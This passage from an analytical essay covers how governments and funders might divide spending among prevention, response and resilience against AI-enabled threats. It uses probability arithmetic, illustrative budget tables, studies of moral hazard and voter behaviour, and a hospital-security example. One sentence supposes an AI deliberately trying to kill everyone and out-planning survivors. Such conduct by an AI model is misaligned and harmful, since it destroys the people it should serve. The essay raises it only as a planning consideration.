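where c is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%. Then p is 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and halving any of the three probabilities reduces it to one in 2,000.

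A cut of one percentage point reduces the total risk more when the probability being cut is smaller. Lowering c from 20% to 19% reduces the total risk by a twentieth, while lowering e from 5% to 4% reduces it by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they could halve each probability.

This rule does not imply equal spending, because halving one probability may cost far more than halving another. Here are some invented prices, in millions of pounds.

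| Layer | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Response | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Resilience (last layer only) | 40 | 80 | 160 |

With £50 million, the best purchase is two halvings of prevention and one of response, which divide the risk by eight. An equal split would give each layer about £17 million, enough for only one complete halving. Resilience becomes competitive only when the budget reaches £90 million, because the next halving then costs £40 million in every layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise favour funding all three layers only if the total budget is fairly large. A small budget may not cover all the cheapest improvements in even one layer.

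Some probabilities are so close to 100% that money hardly changes them. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so there is little point in funding a response to contain it. The money would do more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. An AI that deliberately tried to kill everyone might make the last layer nearly useless too, since it could anticipate the survivors' plans.

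The formula leaves out some connections between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. Some events can also weaken every layer at once, as when a regional war destroys the international cooperation that prevention, response and recovery depend on.

### The case for favouring earlier layers

In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Vasco Grilo accepts the arithmetic but doubts that the probability of extinction is the right thing to minimise. He wants to compare the value of saving a life in disasters of different sizes, weighted by how likely each size is.

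Let r be the population before a disaster divided by the population after it. Grilo assumes that larger disasters become rarer according to a power law, so the probability density of r is proportional to r^−(α+1). He also supposes that saving a life matters more when fewer people are left, in proportion to r, and that the cost of saving one stays the same. Multiplying the value by the probability density gives

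r × r^−(α+1) = r^−α

which falls as disasters get worse. Using superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk, he calculates an α of about 0.15. Preparing to save a life in a disaster that leaves one person in 1,000 alive is then worth about 35% as much as saving one in normal times. Other experts' estimates give 56%. Grilo predicts on this basis that prevention deserves more money than response, and response more than last-layer resilience.

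Cotton-Barratt replied that the conclusion depends largely on the power law, which makes extinction almost impossible by assumption. The very largest events sometimes have a different cause from smaller ones and happen more often than the frequency of smaller ones would suggest. A powerful new technology could be such a cause. There is no data on disasters that kill most of humanity, so the historical record cannot settle the disagreement.

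Their policy views are closer than this suggests. Cotton-Barratt agrees that society should lean towards response, and especially prevention, because these also protect people from disasters that would not cause extinction. For most AI threats, then, resilience deserves less money than the three-layer formula alone might suggest.

### Lowering the probability or the loss

For events such as an attack on a hospital's computers, comparing expected losses is more useful than comparing extinction risks. An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size.

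*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies these ideas to whole countries, which usually can't buy insurance from anyone else. Its example is an imaginary island that floods every other year. Dikes 6 feet high would reduce this to once every six years, and dikes 15 feet high to once every 11 years. The island can also store food for the flood years.

The dikes make the food store easier to build up. To have 100 pounds of food ready for a flood, the islanders must save all of it in a single dry year without dikes. With low dikes they can save 20 pounds a year over five dry years, and with high dikes 10 pounds a year over ten.

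Suppose one ministry builds the dikes and another stores the food. The first will build too little if it ignores the savings it creates for the second. In some versions of Ihori and McGuire's model, spending on self-protection falls to zero. The journal version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, attributes the problem to "myopic bureaucracies". This result is theoretical and doesn't come from government accounts, but the same thing could easily happen with AI. An agency that tests models before release may never count what a delay saves the hospitals and water companies that would otherwise have to prepare quickly.

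Ehrlich and Becker's terms, self-protection and self-insurance, only roughly match prevention and resilience. Keeping a model away from criminals is self-protection, and a hospital's offline records are self-insurance. But a software patch is self-protection because it makes a break-in less likely, yet it counts as adaptation because the criminals still have the same model.

### A worked example

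Suppose a government has 10 units of money, and spends x on prevention and y on resilience, here in the broad sense that includes defence and response. With no spending, the expected loss is 1. With spending, it is

1/(1+x) × 1/√(1+y)

The first factor is the chance of a dangerous deployment and the second is the damage that follows, both relative to no spending. One unit of prevention halves the chance, and three units of resilience halve the damage. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these curves for a real AI threat.

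At the best split, moving a little money from one side to the other gains nothing. That happens when

1/(1+x) = 1/(2(1+y))

and, since x and y add up to 10, the answer is 7 units for prevention and 3 for resilience. The expected loss falls to about 6% of its original level.

Now suppose that half the probability cannot be prevented, perhaps because foreign companies will publish equivalent models whatever the government does. The first factor becomes 0.5 + 0.5/(1+x). It drops to 0.625 after three units of spending and can never fall below 0.5. The best split becomes about 2.6 units for prevention and 7.4 for resilience.

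| Prevention | Resilience | Loss left if all deployments are preventable | Loss left if half are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 6.3% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.8% | 23.8% |
| 2.6 | 7.4 | 9.6% | 22.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 30.2% | 30.2% |

Prevention still gets a quarter of the budget when it can address only half the problem, because the first money spent on it is so productive. This is the main reason to spend something on preventing a threat even when nobody can fully prevent it.

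The table also suggests how to divide effort when nobody knows how much is preventable. An equal split isn't the best choice in either case, but its loss is less than 10% above the minimum in both. A government that chose 7 and 3 and turned out to be wrong would have a loss about 28% above the minimum. A government that thought the two cases equally likely would have the lowest average loss with about 4 units for prevention and 6 for resilience.

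### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps the assumption that half the probability cannot be prevented and adds one complication at a time.

| Added assumption | Best spending on prevention | Best spending on resilience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| No preparation can reduce half of the damage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Attackers move half of the damage that defences avert to other targets | 5.0 | 5.0 |
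| Each unit of prevention makes resilience spending 10% more effective | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Resilience also reduces losses from natural disasters, which are half as large as those from AI | 1.8 | 8.2 |

Some damage cannot be reduced by any preparation, just as some deployments cannot be prevented. With both limits, even the best split of effort leaves 41% of the original loss. If preparation could not reduce any of the damage, all effort should go to prevention.

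Attackers who switch targets affect the calculation in the same way. Suppose stronger security at city hospitals prevents £20 million of damage, but criminals respond by doing £10 million more damage to rural ones. The country's net gain is £10 million, half of what the city hospitals report. This weakens the case for protecting a few prominent organisations, but not for an automatic update that reaches every hospital, because such an update leaves criminals no easier target. A city hospital has no reason to count rural hospitals' losses, so someone at national level needs to count them.

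Prevention can also make resilience more productive by extending the adaptation buffer. In the example, this effect raises the best spending on prevention by about one unit. The benefit disappears if the extra time only adds to a backlog of unrepaired flaws.

Resilience work is most worthwhile when it also helps in other emergencies, as a backup generator does after a storm. *No Place to Hide?* examines which places could best withstand global catastrophes, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks and pandemics. The study finds that self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems tend to help in many of them.

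However, it finds no place on Earth that can withstand them all, and some helpful features conflict. An isolated island may escape a pandemic and then run short of parts it used to import. A planner should therefore credit a measure with wider benefits only after checking which other emergencies it would help with.

### Whether resilience weakens prevention

All these calculations assume that spending on resilience doesn't change people's willingness to prevent harm. But such spending could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear much of the loss. If officials believe that hospitals can survive an attack, they may stop pressing AI companies for better safeguards.

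In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested a similar worry about climate policy in an online experiment with 2,284 Americans. Some participants read about reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, a possible way to cool the planet without cutting emissions. Others read about ordinary emission cuts or about racism. The researchers asked about several topics to conceal their interest in climate change, then measured support for a carbon tax, intentions to cut emissions, clicks on petition links and donations of money that participants had earned in the study.

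Reading about the technology made no detectable difference, and the statistical tests gave evidence against any effect large enough to matter. Of the earlier experiments Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, one found that such information reduced support for cutting emissions, two found that it increased support for action, and one found no effect.

Information about adapting to climate change has also done little to reduce support for prevention. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found in one experiment that this information led political moderates to treat climate change as a higher priority. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither experiment gave evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions.

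*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) studied 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a video that presented cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, as a way to adapt to climate change. They became more supportive of the national policy for cutting farm emissions than farmers who saw no video. Learning how to protect themselves may have reminded them that the danger was real. But the video did not change what farmers planted, according to applications for the cover-crop subsidy.

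People behave differently when prevention and protection compete for the same money. In *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation*, McEvoy, Haller and Blanco (2019) gave groups of four this choice in a laboratory game. Each player had 10 tokens and faced a possible loss of 20. Each token spent on mitigation cut the probability of the loss by 2.5 percentage points for the whole group, while each token spent on adaptation cut only the buyer's own loss, by 1.5 tokens. If all four players spent everything on mitigation, nobody would suffer the loss.

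In the first round, players spent an average of 6.69 tokens on mitigation when it was their only option and 5.44 when they could also protect themselves. Letting players make non-binding pledges about their contributions raised the figure to 7.31, but this advantage faded over ten rounds. So resilience can draw money away from prevention, at least when resilience benefits the buyer and prevention benefits everyone.

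None of these experiments studied the few company executives and officials who matter most for AI. Evidence from insurance may be a better guide to how they would behave. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* reviews research linking wider car insurance coverage to more traffic deaths, particularly under no-fault rules, which make drivers less likely to be sued for causing an accident. It reports no evidence that seat-belt laws led to riskier driving.

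Resilience measures might make AI companies more careless if they reduce the penalty for causing harm, as no-fault insurance does for drivers. A public fund that compensated every victim at no charge to the company might have this effect. A hospital's offline records should have little effect on the company's care, because it would still be penalized for the harm it caused. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping developers liable for at least some of the damage and by refusing to relax release rules merely because a resilience plan exists.

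### Countries with weaker protection

Much of the harm from publishing a model's weights may fall outside the developer's own country, so good defences there are not enough to make the release acceptable. Suppose that, without defences, the release would cause £1 billion of damage in each of two countries, and that the rich one can avert 90% of its damage and the poor one 10%. A regulator in the rich country sees a domestic loss of £100 million, but the two countries together lose £1 billion.

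Many defences depend on things that poor countries often lack. Recovering from a cyberattack takes engineers who can rebuild a power company's computers, and stopping an outbreak takes laboratories, clean water and reliable supply chains. Governments also need contacts at AI companies to get early warnings. A new democracy fighting an insurgency may have none of these, and may face large amounts of AI-generated propaganda in languages that the companies barely monitor.

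Some protections spread easily. Airports around the world copied new security rules after the attacks of September 2001, and a browser update reaches every country where people use the browser. Other protections require institutions that take decades to build. A poor country could instead buy protection from a foreign company, but would then depend on that company or its home government to keep the service running.

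Openly available models may also bring the greatest benefits to countries that can't afford to train their own. A release decision should therefore count expected harms and benefits everywhere, with special attention to the least protected places. Developers and rich governments could also pay for defences abroad. This is partly in their own interest, because criminals can attack a rich country from a poorly protected network in another country. Even Australia, which *No Place to Hide?* finds resilient to the widest range of catastrophes, would depend on international trade and cooperation.

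### What voters reward

Governments may underfund both prevention and resilience because neither wins many votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

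Relief is easier to see than prevention. A family knows when it has received a relief cheque, but may never learn that a new drainage channel kept its house from flooding. Efforts to prevent harm from AI have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. A school that receives emergency help after a cyberattack will remember it, but schools that avoided the attack have no particular reason to thank whoever paid for their software updates.

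The finding comes from floods, storms and similar disasters in one country, so it may not apply exactly to AI attacks. Voters might blame an AI company for an attack and demand tougher rules, which would help prevention. Still, politicians have good reason to make preparedness funding hard for later governments to cut, for example through a dedicated levy or a legal duty on water companies. Publishing the results of practical tests would also let voters judge preparedness before a disaster.

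### What funders spend

The largest announced sum for AI resilience, the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, is the hardest to interpret. Zaremba explains that it also covers a separate programme on life sciences and curing diseases, with no published division between the two. The Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year. When Zaremba wrote, its AI resilience programme was finalising just over $130 million in grants.

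Only part of the $130 million is for resilience in the usual sense. The programme covers biological and cyber defences, but also the safety of AI models, which is mostly prevention, and the effects of AI on young people. The UK AI Security Institute's £4 million grant scheme has a narrower focus but is much smaller.

Other spending is just as hard to classify. Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing, for example, may have cost the company less than their announced value of $100 million. A hospital that replaces old computers improves its security without calling the purchase AI resilience. Adding up budgets with "AI" in the title would therefore miss much of the effort.

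Climate policy offers a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The OECD's figures count money that rich countries provide or raise for poorer ones, so they leave out most of what rich countries spend on sea walls and air conditioning at home.

A funder learns more by asking what the next £1 million would achieve in prevention and in resilience than by matching a percentage from another field. There is no reason to make 27% a target for AI. In the worked example, the best share for resilience ranged from 30% to 82% with fairly modest changes in the assumptions. The ratio of the cost estimates for pandemic prevention and vaccine capacity is no more useful.

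### Choosing measures for one threat

A planner can handle a single threat in six steps:

1. Define the threat as a fixed capability, and name who would use it and what they would damage.
2. Estimate when the capability will be widely available, and how much of the danger prevention could remove before and after that date.
3. List measures of both kinds, and reject any defence that nobody could put in place in time to be useful.
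4. Estimate how much of the remaining loss each measure would remove. Subtract damage that attackers would shift to other targets, and add benefits in other countries and other emergencies.
5. Fund the measure that saves the most per pound, recalculate the remaining loss, and repeat until the money runs out or no measure saves more than it costs.
6. Give each measure an owner and a deadline, and revise the estimates after a major model release or a serious incident.

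Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI-assisted attacks on a country's hospitals would cause £100 million of damage a year. The planner has four options.

| Measure | Cost per year | Share of the remaining loss it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline patient records | £2 million | 30% |
| Automatic patching | £5 million | 40% |
| Stronger safeguards on models that domestic companies host | £2 million | 10% |
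| Separate networks for medical equipment | £10 million | 20% |

Offline records come first because they save £30 million for £2 million. Patching then saves 40% of the remaining £70 million expected loss, or £28 million. The safeguards save only £4.2 million of the remaining £42 million because many attackers use open-weight models, but that is still twice their cost. The planner has now spent £9 million and reduced the expected loss to £37.8 million.

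Separate networks would save another £7.6 million and cost £10 million, so on these figures the planner should leave them out. They would be worth buying if they also prevented £3 million a year of damage from ordinary computer faults, or if open-weight models improved enough to double the remaining loss. Choosing in this order can go wrong when two measures work only together, such as an alarm and the staff to answer it, so the planner should price them as one.

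This method suits losses that a country can survive and measure in money. For a threat that could kill a large share of humanity, a small error in the probability can change the expected loss by billions of pounds. A planner facing such a threat would do better to return to counting halvings, and to spend some money on every layer where a halving is still affordable.
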